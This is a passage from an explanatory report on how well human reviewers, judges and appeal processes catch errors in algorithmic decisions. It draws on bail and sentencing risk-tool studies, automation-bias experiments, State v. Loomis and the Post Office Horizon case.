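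The recommendations made no significant difference to the judges' mistakes. Judges set cash bail about as often with them as without them, and showed no clear skill at choosing which recommendations to override.

The 1,891 cases are about 40% of those in the trial, but the final results agree. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the advice moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all defendants in the group with the advice committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

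The trial never let the tool decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well it would have performed. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. It would also have made more mistakes overall when the outcome measured was new violent crime. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it was also harsher than the judges.

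### Why the two studies disagree

Judges in the two places overrode their tools at similar rates. In Dane County, judges who saw the advice went against 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of recommendations for a signature bond. In the mid-Atlantic city, the figures were 54% and 12%. Yet most judges in the city did worse than their tool, while the Dane County judges did better than theirs.

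The studies' results may differ mainly because of how strict each tool was compared with the judges. The mid-Atlantic tool recommended detaining about 16% of people, and judges detained 17%, so they were about equally strict. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and judges set it in 25%. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness from their comparison, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations without that adjustment.

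A judge can make fewer mistakes than a tool just by setting cash bail less often, even if she is worse at identifying who is dangerous. About 5% of the Dane County defendants committed a new violent crime. Suppose 5 of 100 defendants would do so, and a tool ranks all 100 perfectly by risk but recommends cash bail for 36. It catches all 5 but makes 31 mistakes, all of them needless bail. A judge who sets bail for 25 people chosen at random would do so needlessly for about 24 and miss about 4 of the 5, making about 28 mistakes in total.

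The Dane County result is good evidence that judges protected defendants from an overly strict tool, but weak evidence that they were better than the tool at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. The protection matters just as much to a defendant who would otherwise have had to raise cash bail. An agency could provide the same protection by changing the tool's cutoff, but until it does, someone has to override the tool.

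All this depends on how bad each mistake is. The random judge does better only if missing a violent criminal is less than about twice as bad as setting needless bail, and most people would say it is far worse than that. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated when the judges were clearly preferable to the tool. For violent crime, a needless cash bail had to be at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed criminal, and for missed court dates, at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as a needless bail can't conclude from this trial that the judges did better.

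The tools also differed in quality, and a bad tool is much easier to improve on than a good one. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from its own defendants' records, updated it several times, and got predictions nearly as good as those of a more sophisticated machine learning model. In Dane County, people with high risk scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the PSA didn't sort risk well there.

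The decisions also differed. Detention physically stops someone from missing court, but a person who pays cash bail goes home. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the choice of bail could change the behavior of only about 5% of Dane County defendants. If that is right, neither a better tool nor a better judge could have reduced misconduct much, although either could have spared people needless bail.

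### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarized in a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations and that its influence on them shrank over time. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied.

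A simulation in which judges followed every recommendation suggests that their actual departures lengthened sentences on balance, sent more people to prison and slightly reduced reoffending. But Stevenson and Doleac had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If the judges were good at spotting danger that the score missed, their departures prevented more crime than the simulation suggests.

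### New York judges and a very lenient tool

New York City's tool predicts only whether people will return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of people.

When the tool recommended unconditional release, judges followed it in 83% of misdemeanor cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. When it recommended against unconditional release in a violent felony case, they agreed 96% of the time. So when judges departed from the recommendation in felony cases, they were overwhelmingly stricter.

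Some of these were probably not overrides. Goh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the judges had looked at the tool's advice, and the Dane County trial shows how often judges differ from advice they have never seen.

The tool seems fairly accurate, with an AUC of about 0.80. Of the people charged with violent felonies whom it recommended for release and who were released, 92% attended every court date. Goh and colleagues take figures like this as a sign that judges are too harsh. But the 92% covers only people who were released, so it would be just as high if judges had jailed precisely the defendants most likely to miss court.

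The factors associated with the departures are better evidence. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation for people with earlier convictions, missed court dates or unstable housing. The score already includes these factors, so judges were counting them twice. Federal probation officers did something similar.

The judges also followed release recommendations in only 11% of violent felony cases involving firearms or other weapons, compared with 48% of those involving assault. Yet earlier research in New York found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to return to court, so if the judges were trying to predict who would return, their overrides seem to go in the wrong direction.

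Perhaps the judges were worried about shootings. New York law doesn't let judges set bail because someone seems dangerous, but it requires them to consider any history of using or possessing a gun. A judge could reasonably find these rules confusing.

Judges' overrides also introduced a racial gap that was almost absent from the tool's recommendations. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for 78% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants. Judges followed that recommendation for 26% of the Black defendants and 43% of the white ones. When Goh and colleagues controlled for factors such as criminal history, the gap fell by about half, to 9 percentage points.

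The borough mattered at least as much. Among people charged with nonviolent felonies and recommended for release, 72% were released in the Bronx and about 40% in Manhattan. The boroughs have different defendants and prosecutors, but those differences probably don't explain all of a gap this large.

### When some judges follow the advice and others don't

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, used differences in how often judges followed release recommendations to test whether overriding them made anyone safer. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% did so more than 70% of the time.

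The judges who followed the advice most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, but the defendants assigned to each group reoffended at the same rate. This comparison largely avoids the selective labels problem because it counts everyone assigned to a judge, including those the judge jailed. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, the stricter judges' extra detention did not measurably reduce crime.

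When the judges departed from the tool's advice, they often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool's advice more. The researchers could not explain about half of the variation between judges with what they knew about them, so what happens to a defendant like Luis may depend a good deal on which judge is on duty.

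### Why override rates don't measure correction

The table puts these results next to those for probation officers. For judges, "upward" means harsher than the tool advised.

| Setting | How often humans departed from the tool | Direction | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal probation | 10.6% | About 99% upward | Worse among people with overrides |
| Ontario, corrections | 15.4% | About 94% upward | Generally worse |
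| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | 18% | Slightly more upward than downward | Worse for about 90% of judges, better for 10% |
| Dane County, bail | About 25% when judges saw the advice | About 70% downward | Less needless bail than the tool alone |
| Virginia, sentencing | Often | Harsher on balance | Slightly less reoffending, more prison |
| New York City, release | 17% to 70% of release recommendations, depending on the charge | Mostly upward in felony cases | Unclear, because judges chose who got out |
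| RAND study, release | From under 30% to over 60% of release recommendations, depending on the judge | Upward, since it covers release advice only | More detention, no difference in reoffending |

A low override rate could mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking it, while a high rate could mean that reviewers catch many errors or create many. In the mid-Atlantic city, the better and weaker judges overrode recommendations about equally often, so an auditor could not have distinguished them by override rate alone.

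The rate and direction of a judge's overrides don't reliably show whether they correct the tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool recommends jailing ten people, four of whom would commit a crime if released. Two judges each release five of the ten, so both have an override rate of 50%, and all their overrides are toward release. The first judge releases five people who would not commit a crime, which corrects five mistakes and makes none. The second releases all four who would commit a crime and one who would not, which corrects one mistake and makes four.

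It would be better to compare what happened to people whose outcome the human changed with what happened to similar people whose outcome the human left alone. This comparison requires random assignment or something close to it, and most agencies that publish override rates have neither.

The direction of an override matters when applying these results to appeals, which are almost always requests for leniency. In the mid-Atlantic city, about ten people in every 100 were in jail although the tool had recommended release, and appeals wouldn't create cases like these. A comparison at a fixed release rate can't separate the damage done by harsher overrides from that done by more lenient ones, so the average of 2.4 points could make appeals look worse than they would be. However, people whom the mid-Atlantic judges released against the tool's advice committed misconduct considerably more often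 than people they released in line with it.

### Judges who aren't trying to predict

Judges, like probation officers, may have aims other than prediction, so these comparisons can count a deliberate choice as a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. A judge might accept some risk that Luis will miss court and release him because he looks after his disabled mother. If he misses a hearing, the release is counted as an error, though the judge may still think it was right.

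The objection is strongest for sentencing, where the law expects judges to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. It is weaker for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law ruled out other aims. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges were favoring particular groups. They compared defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and found that at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation that judges were considering family circumstances, such as those of Luis's mother, since they could be doing so within each group.

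Predicting missed court dates is "enormously difficult for all people", according to Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. Another approach, which assumes less about what judges want, is to look for decisions that no reasonable set of preferences could explain. Rambachan did this with the New York records that Kleinberg and colleagues had used to study unaided judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. This figure is a minimum and comes from a different city from the 90%, so the two don't contradict each other, but the 20% is safer for anyone who doubts that judges care only about misconduct.

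Having other aims doesn't justify every override. A New York judge who jails someone to prevent a shooting may be acting sensibly, but the state's bail law rules out that reason, so the defendant has a fair complaint even if the judge's prediction is right. Virginia law did allow judges to weigh other factors, and their overrides seem to have reduced crime slightly while increasing time in prison. Whether that corrected the tool depends on how much prison time is justified to prevent one crime.

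## How does deference limit what a reviewer can catch?

Suppose Dana appeals with her new delivery contract, and the lender's reviewer thinks the software probably made a mistake. He may still turn her down. The law may require him to uphold reasonable decisions, or his employer may want a written justification for every reversal. He may worry about being blamed if she defaults. Or he may assume software is generally more reliable than he is.

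Any of these can create a deference norm, which is a rule, instruction or habit that makes a reviewer leave the first decision standing unless there is a strong reason to change it. The remedy depends on the cause, so a new legal standard won't help a reviewer who defers because he is afraid of his manager.

### What the law tells a reviewer to leave alone

American appeals courts give the first decision more or less weight depending on the type of question. In de novo review, which they use mostly for questions of law, judges decide the matter as if nobody had decided it before.

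An appeal court usually reviews a trial judge's findings of fact for clear error. The US Supreme Court defined this in *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1948) as a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". It added in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) that if the evidence supports two views, a trial judge who picks either one hasn't clearly erred.

For matters of judgment, such as the length of a sentence, appeal courts look for an abuse of discretion. They uphold the decision if a reasonable judge could have made it.

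In a fresh review, Dana gets the loan if the reviewer would have approved it. Under a clear error standard, he overturns the refusal only if he is firmly convinced that the software was wrong about, say, her income. Under an abuse of discretion standard, he upholds the refusal if a sensible lender could have refused her, even if he would have lent her the money himself. This last standard demands stronger proof and also counts fewer decisions as mistakes.

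Appeal courts defer on facts partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses and they didn't. That reason doesn't apply to Dana's case, because the software never heard from her and the reviewer can. But the software may draw on the records of thousands of past borrowers, far more than the reviewer has met. He therefore has some reason to defer to it on how often couriers with her record default, but very little on whether her contract is genuine.

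Laws on automated decisions often don't specify how much a reviewer should defer to the original decision. California, for example, doesn't require reviewers to decide the case afresh, whereas the old British rule provided for a "fresh decision". If the law doesn't specify this, the reviewer's office in effect sets the standard.

### Rules that make a reversal more work

Many offices require reviewers to give reasons or get approval when they depart from an automated recommendation, but not when they agree with it. Federal probation officers, for instance, need a supervisor's approval to override a score.

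Suppose Dana's reviewer can uphold a refusal in 5 minutes but needs 40 to overturn one, because he has to write a memo and find a manager to sign it. In a four-hour afternoon he can uphold 48 refusals or overturn 6. If his employer judges him by how many files he closes, he'll need to feel quite sure a refusal was wrong before he starts a memo.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a data annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error put in less effort and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference.

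Written reasons are still useful because they let other people check reversals and may discourage careless ones. An office could keep that benefit and remove most of the bias by also requiring reasons for upholding a decision.

### Deference as a threshold

A simple model shows how deference makes a reviewer miss mistakes, whatever causes it. Each appeal gets a number for how strong the evidence of a mistake looks to the reviewer. For right decisions, these numbers follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong decisions, the spread is the same but the mean is 1. The two curves overlap a good deal, so the evidence of a mistake looks stronger for some right decisions than for some wrong ones.

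The reviewer overturns a decision if its number is above a threshold *t*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, then:

share of wrong decisions overturned = 1 − Φ(*t* − 1)

share of right decisions overturned = 1 − Φ(*t*)

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 reduces the share of wrong decisions the reviewer catches from 69% to 16%, and the share of right decisions he overturns from 31% to 2%. The table also includes a reviewer whose evidence doesn't distinguish wrong decisions from right ones, so both have a mean of 0, and one with better evidence, for whom wrong decisions have a mean of 2.

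| Threshold | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions overturned, no useful evidence | Wrong decisions overturned, some evidence | Wrong decisions overturned, better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 16% | 50% |

A reviewer with no useful evidence overturns right and wrong decisions at the same rate, whatever his threshold for overturning. Telling him to overturn decisions more readily produces more reversals, but they are no better chosen than random ones.

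In the earlier lending example, 1,000 wronged people and 900 correctly treated people appealed. A reviewer with some evidence and a threshold of 0.5 would correct 691 mistakes and create 278 new ones. With a threshold of 2, he would correct 159 and create about 20. The correction share, out of all 10,000 people the lender wronged, falls from 6.9% to 1.6%. The overturn rate falls from 51% to 9%, so the software would look much more accurate even though it hadn't changed.

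The best threshold depends on how many of the reviewed decisions are wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is:

best threshold = 0.5 + ln(*R*)

Here *R* is the number of right decisions for every wrong one, multiplied by how bad it is to overturn a right decision compared with upholding a wrong one. If half of the appeals deserve to succeed and the two mistakes are equally bad, *R* is 1 and the best threshold is 0.5. With the same mix of appeals, a reviewer who uses a threshold of 2 is acting as if overturning a right decision were about 4.5 times as bad as upholding a wrong one. Some lenders might believe that, but they should have to defend it.

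The formula also shows why a rule that suits overrides can be wrong for appeals. Suppose an official checks every recommendation, one in ten is wrong, and overturning a right recommendation is as bad as accepting a wrong one. *R* is then 9 and the best threshold is about 2.7, at which the official catches only 4% or 5% of the wrong recommendations. Catching more would mean overturning too many right ones. Appealed decisions are usually wrong much more often, so an agency that uses its override policy for appeals will probably make reviewers too cautious.

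### Kentucky judges who already knew the risk

People may follow a recommendation because they learn something from it or because it protects them from blame. These explanations are hard to separate because people usually receive a risk score and a recommendation together. Albright was able to separate them in Kentucky, where the two did not come together.

In Kentucky, a court employee phoned a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The employee could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high, based on a checklist worth up to 24 points, where 14 or more meant high risk. On June 8, 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

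If recommendations only inform judges, this one should have had no effect, because a judge who had heard "moderate risk" already knew everything it could convey. If recommendations also change what a judge stands to lose, judges should have become more lenient toward people at low and moderate risk but not toward people at high risk.

Judges became more lenient only where the recommendation applied. Across about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail, meaning they didn't have to pay to be released, rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. The share for high-risk defendants barely changed.

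Albright then compared defendants who scored 13, just inside the moderate range, with those who scored 14. After the law took effect, those who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of this gap came from other differences, because people who scored 13 also had a better risk label and fewer earlier felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the recommendation seems to have added 6.2 points, compared with a base rate of 16%.

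The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the risk level by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation alone is 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

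Another check looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that these defendants are low risk, yet the share who got lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Blame could explain this. In Albright's model, a judge who grants lenient bail risks criticism if the defendant misses court or commits a crime. A judge who sets money bail risks criticism for jailing someone who can't pay, but nobody can prove that the detained person would have behaved well. Suppose Luis has a 10% chance of misconduct, for which the judge would receive 50 units of blame, so the expected blame for leniency is 5 units. Money bail has a 40% chance of keeping him in jail, for which she would receive 10 units, so its expected blame is 4 and she sets money bail. If the legislature then recommends release and takes some of the blame for misconduct,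 the judge's share falls from 50 units to 35. The expected blame for leniency is now 3.5, so she releases Luis, even though she has learned nothing new about him.

Albright inferred the role of blame from judges' decisions and didn't measure it directly. Judges may also have felt they ought to respect the legislature, or disliked having to give a reason. The study is strong evidence that something other than information changed their decisions, but it is weaker evidence about what that was.

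There are also anecdotes about blame. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. A school therapist described the opposite pressure, asking how anyone could let a person go after software had flagged them as high risk. Dana's reviewer faces the same pressure as the therapist. If he upholds the refusal, he can blame the software, but if he overturns it and she defaults, he can be blamed for approving the loan.

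Recommendations can also influence people even when they are wrong. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that when officials made arithmetic mistakes in calculating the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines, those mistakes affected the sentence the judge gave.

### Kentucky judges drifted back

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the Kentucky law changed how judges set bail at first, but that they gradually returned to their old habits. The number of people released before trial rose only slightly, partly because release without money bail isn't the only way out of jail. So a recommendation can strongly affect marginal decisions in its first two years and still do little to change a court system in the long run.

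The law also helped some defendants more than others. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier paper by the same author as the study of recommendations, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the lenient recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also changed their bail decisions more after the law. Racial gaps in bail therefore widened, even though everyone at a given risk level received the same recommendation.

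Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional differences in trends. The two results are compatible because one concerns the kind of bail a judge sets and the other whether the defendant stays in jail. But the finding on bail suggests that deference may depend on the race of the person affected. If a reviewer needs less evidence to overturn a decision against a white applicant, the same appeals process will correct more mistakes for white applicants.

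### Do people trust machines too much?

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Experiments find it fairly often.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. People who saw a risk tool's prediction did better than people who didn't, but worse than the tool alone. They couldn't reliably judge the tool's accuracy or their own. The tool's predictions also raised their estimates more when the defendant was Black.

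*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 2,140 people made mock decisions about bail and government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also made them give risk more weight. In the loan task, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. A reviewer who thinks he is only taking the score into account may therefore end up caring less about why Dana needs the van.

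Training may not stop reviewers from deferring to wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. All could consult a language model's advice on six written cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged about 85% among doctors given sound advice and 73% among those given advice with planted errors. The trial was small, and doctors treating real patients might check advice more carefully, or less carefully at the end of a long shift.

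Judges, by contrast, often ignore risk tools. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found through interviews that Pennsylvania judges generally disregarded a new sentencing tool. Virginia judges paid less attention to their tool over time, and in Dane County the tool's advice changed only a small proportion of decisions.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Participants in an online experiment have no experience of the task and no stake in the result, so the machine's answer is often their best clue. A judge has decided thousands of cases and may resent a tool that somebody else chose. Appeal reviewers could resemble either group. A new employee at the lender who reads 60 refusals a day is probably more like the online participants, while a tribunal member with twenty years of experience is more like the judges.

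Distrust doesn't necessarily make someone a good reviewer, either. About 90% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, although they overrode it often. In the model, a judge like this has a low threshold for disagreeing but poor evidence. She disagrees with the tool readily, but not much more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide how much a judge may rely on a risk tool. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

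Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. He knew what information had gone into them but not how much each item counted. He also objected that the tool described groups of people instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

The court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers in his own questionnaire, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. It also ruled that in future cases judges may not let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that no study has validated it for Wisconsin, and that research suggests such tools rate too many minority defendants as high risk.

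The warnings should make judges trust the scores somewhat less, but they don't help a judge work out whether a particular person's score is wrong. If COMPAS overstated Loomis's risk, a judge who had read every warning still couldn't have known it. The judge could give all high scores less weight, but this would help people the tool had rated correctly as well as those whose risk it had overstated.

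The requirement of independent reasons is also easy to satisfy. Someone with a high score usually has a criminal record, so a judge who was swayed by the score can cite the record instead. An appeal court that defers to the judge on sentencing will then have little reason to intervene.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as presuming that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

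Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, complained to the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office warned that prosecutions of subpostmasters could fail merely because the accounts didn't meet the "technical requirements". The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption replaced section 69 in 2000.

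Subpostmasters run local post office branches and had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk in May 2024.

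The Ministry of Justice explains that, under the presumption, the prosecution has to prove the software was working correctly if a defendant shows that it *may* not have been. In the model's terms, this is a low threshold, but the subpostmasters couldn't meet it because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of Horizon's faults and didn't properly disclose it. To a court, an innocent subpostmaster's denial looked much like a thief's. Reversing the presumption would still have helped, because the Post Office would have had to produce evidence about the system itself.

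A court that looked at all the cases together would have had better evidence. Convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50, which should have prompted somebody to ask whether the software was at fault. The Post Office might have replied that better software was catching thieves who used to get away with it, and a judge hearing one case had no easy way to test that explanation.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the presumption in early 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 and argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew that proposal and made a milder one in March. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court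 was satisfied that it was reliable.

She withdrew that version too, after the minister, Baroness Levitt, offered to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, thought this might be right but said it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, as Parallel Parliament records. Baroness Kidron called the proposal a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act in May 2026, according to UK Parliament.

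Meanwhile, the Post Office was opposing the first appeal to reach the Court of Appeal over Capture, the faulty software that branches used before Horizon. The woman in that case had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for a ruling.

Governments have defended the presumption mainly on practical grounds. An earlier minister argued that nearly all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could cause long delays, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Section 69 could now cover every text message and email in a trial, and making prosecutors prove that each phone worked would be wasteful.

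But a narrower rule could avoid most of that. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and leaving out messages, photographs and breathalyzer readings. Other countries also have stricter rules, and their courts still function. Parallel Parliament reports that Lord Arbuthnot described to the Lords a letter in which Levitt wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that in Germany a system must meet formal test protocols before a court relies on its output. Probable Futures, an academic project, wants prosecutors and software developers to bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable.

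### When deference protects people

Deference looks better if many reviewers are bad at their job. Suppose a lender has ten reviewers who each get 100 appeals, 40 of them against wrong decisions. One reviewer sees some evidence of error, as in the model, and the other nine see nothing useful. With a threshold of 0.5, the good reviewer removes about 9 mistakes on balance, but each of the others adds about 6, so together they leave the lender with 46 more mistakes than it started with. With a threshold of 2, they leave it with about one fewer. A lender that can't tell which reviewer is good might reasonably order them all to be cautious. The mid-Atlantic city had much the same problem with its judges.

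Deference also makes outcomes more consistent. When two reviewers in the model independently read the same decision, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 reduces how often they disagree from 43% to 27% if the decision is wrong, and from 43% to 4% if it is right. Consistency matters because a courier who is refused a loan can fairly complain if another with the same income and contract gets one because a more generous reviewer read the file.

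However, this consistency is only as good as the original decisions. If a system's mistakes are rare and scattered, leaving most decisions alone does limited harm. But Robodebt and Horizon had faults that could affect thousands of people in the same way. When a fault is that widespread, a cautious reviewer who treats people alike upholds the same mistake against each of them.

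## What does a reviewer need in order to correct errors?

A reviewer who is willing to overturn a decision still has to find out that it was wrong. The reviewer can spot some errors from a single document, but others don't show up in any one person's file.

### Three errors in Dana's file

Suppose Dana's lender refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their monthly income. The software puts her income at $3,000 and her payments at $1,350, which is 45%. But $300 of those payments are for a loan she has already paid off. With a letter from her old bank confirming this, the reviewer can correct her payments to $1,050, or 35% of her income, and approve the loan without judging either Dana or the software.

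Now suppose the software has the right payments, $1,050, but divides them by last month's income. Dana earned only $1,800 that month because her van had broken down, so the result is 58%. The lender's own policy is to use average income over twelve months, which is $3,000. Every figure in the file is accurate, so checking them one by one would not reveal the mistake. Dana can spot it only if the lender tells her both the rule and the income figure it used.

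Finally, suppose Dana passes the debt test, but the software predicts that 30% of couriers with her record will default, and the lender's limit is 20%. If the prediction is right, 70 of every 100 such couriers would repay, but their files look just like those of the other 30. A reviewer with only Dana's file can't tell whether she would repay. The prediction could also be too high, with only 15% of such couriers defaulting. A reviewer could detect that error from the repayment records of several hundred similar couriers, if the lender had ever lent to them, but not from Dana's file alone.

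### Notices and reasons that people can use

Dana won't think of sending the bank's letter unless she knows that the lender refused her because of her debts. Audits of American food aid give some idea of how often this first step fails. Auditors check a sample of cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended a household's benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), whether or not the household appealed. In fiscal year 2023, states sent no notice in 7% of cases and a late one in another 4%, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Auditors rated 18% of notices inaccurate and 15% unclear or not specific enough, with some overlap. These figures cover all such decisions, not just automated ones.

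An accurate notice can still be too vague to help someone find an error. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. If an employer tells a rejected applicant only that it considered "employment information", she has nothing to investigate. She can check whether its records omit a job, or whether it applied its criterion properly, if it tells her that it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve.

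Dana may still be unable to prove the error at this stage, but Huang and Grote ask only for evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. Her own calculation that her payments are 35% of her income should be enough to make somebody open the file, and the bank's letter should be enough for them to change the result.

A lender should require much less evidence to review a refusal than to change it, because a needless review costs little. Say a review takes $30 of staff time, and a wrongful refusal costs Dana and the lender $600 between them. If reviews always find the error, the lender should review any refusal with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. A lender that demands conclusive proof before reviewing a refusal will mostly help people who already have the evidence, and the lender itself holds much of it.

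### Why common explanations don't show that a decision was wrong

A lender could try to give reasons automatically, with software that explains other software. One popular method, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would have led to a different result, for example "you would have got the loan if you had earned $50 more a month".

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this tells Dana very little about whether the refusal was a mistake. Two applicants who differ by $50 a month should get the same answer, so if the software refuses Dana and would approve the other applicant, it is wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be approving the other applicant.

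They prove similar results for two other methods. LIME estimates whether each input raises or lowers the score in cases close to Dana's. If it shows that asking for a *larger* loan would improve her chances, something is probably wrong with the model, but the model's decision about her may still be right. Anchors looks for a set of facts that is enough to produce the same result in nearly all similar cases, and it has the same limitation. Most models make mistakes on some cases close to any given applicant's. An implausible explanation like this could reasonably trigger a review, but it shouldn't overturn a decision.

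The organization can also pick the explanation that suits it. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose case concerned employers' use of personality tests to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. It might be true both that he would have got a job if he'd had a PhD and that he would have got it with a better personality score. Only the second explanation could help him show discrimination, so an employer has an incentive to offer the first.

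Huang and Grote would instead let people ask the model their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows which questions are worth asking. They accept a limit on the number of questions, because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or extract private information. Stewart (2026) proposes a limit of 50 in *Beyond Explanation*. Stewart imagines a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, so the employer has to justify the difference.

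This test suggests that the software lowered her score because of her age, but not that she would have been good at the job. Both papers argue for this kind of access without testing it on real applicants.

### Do people win more often when they can see the evidence?

Stewart also examined the outcomes of 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged decisions that involved an algorithm. Of these, 120 had finished. People who had at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, counting settlements of $50,000 or more as wins. People without access won 1 of 11.

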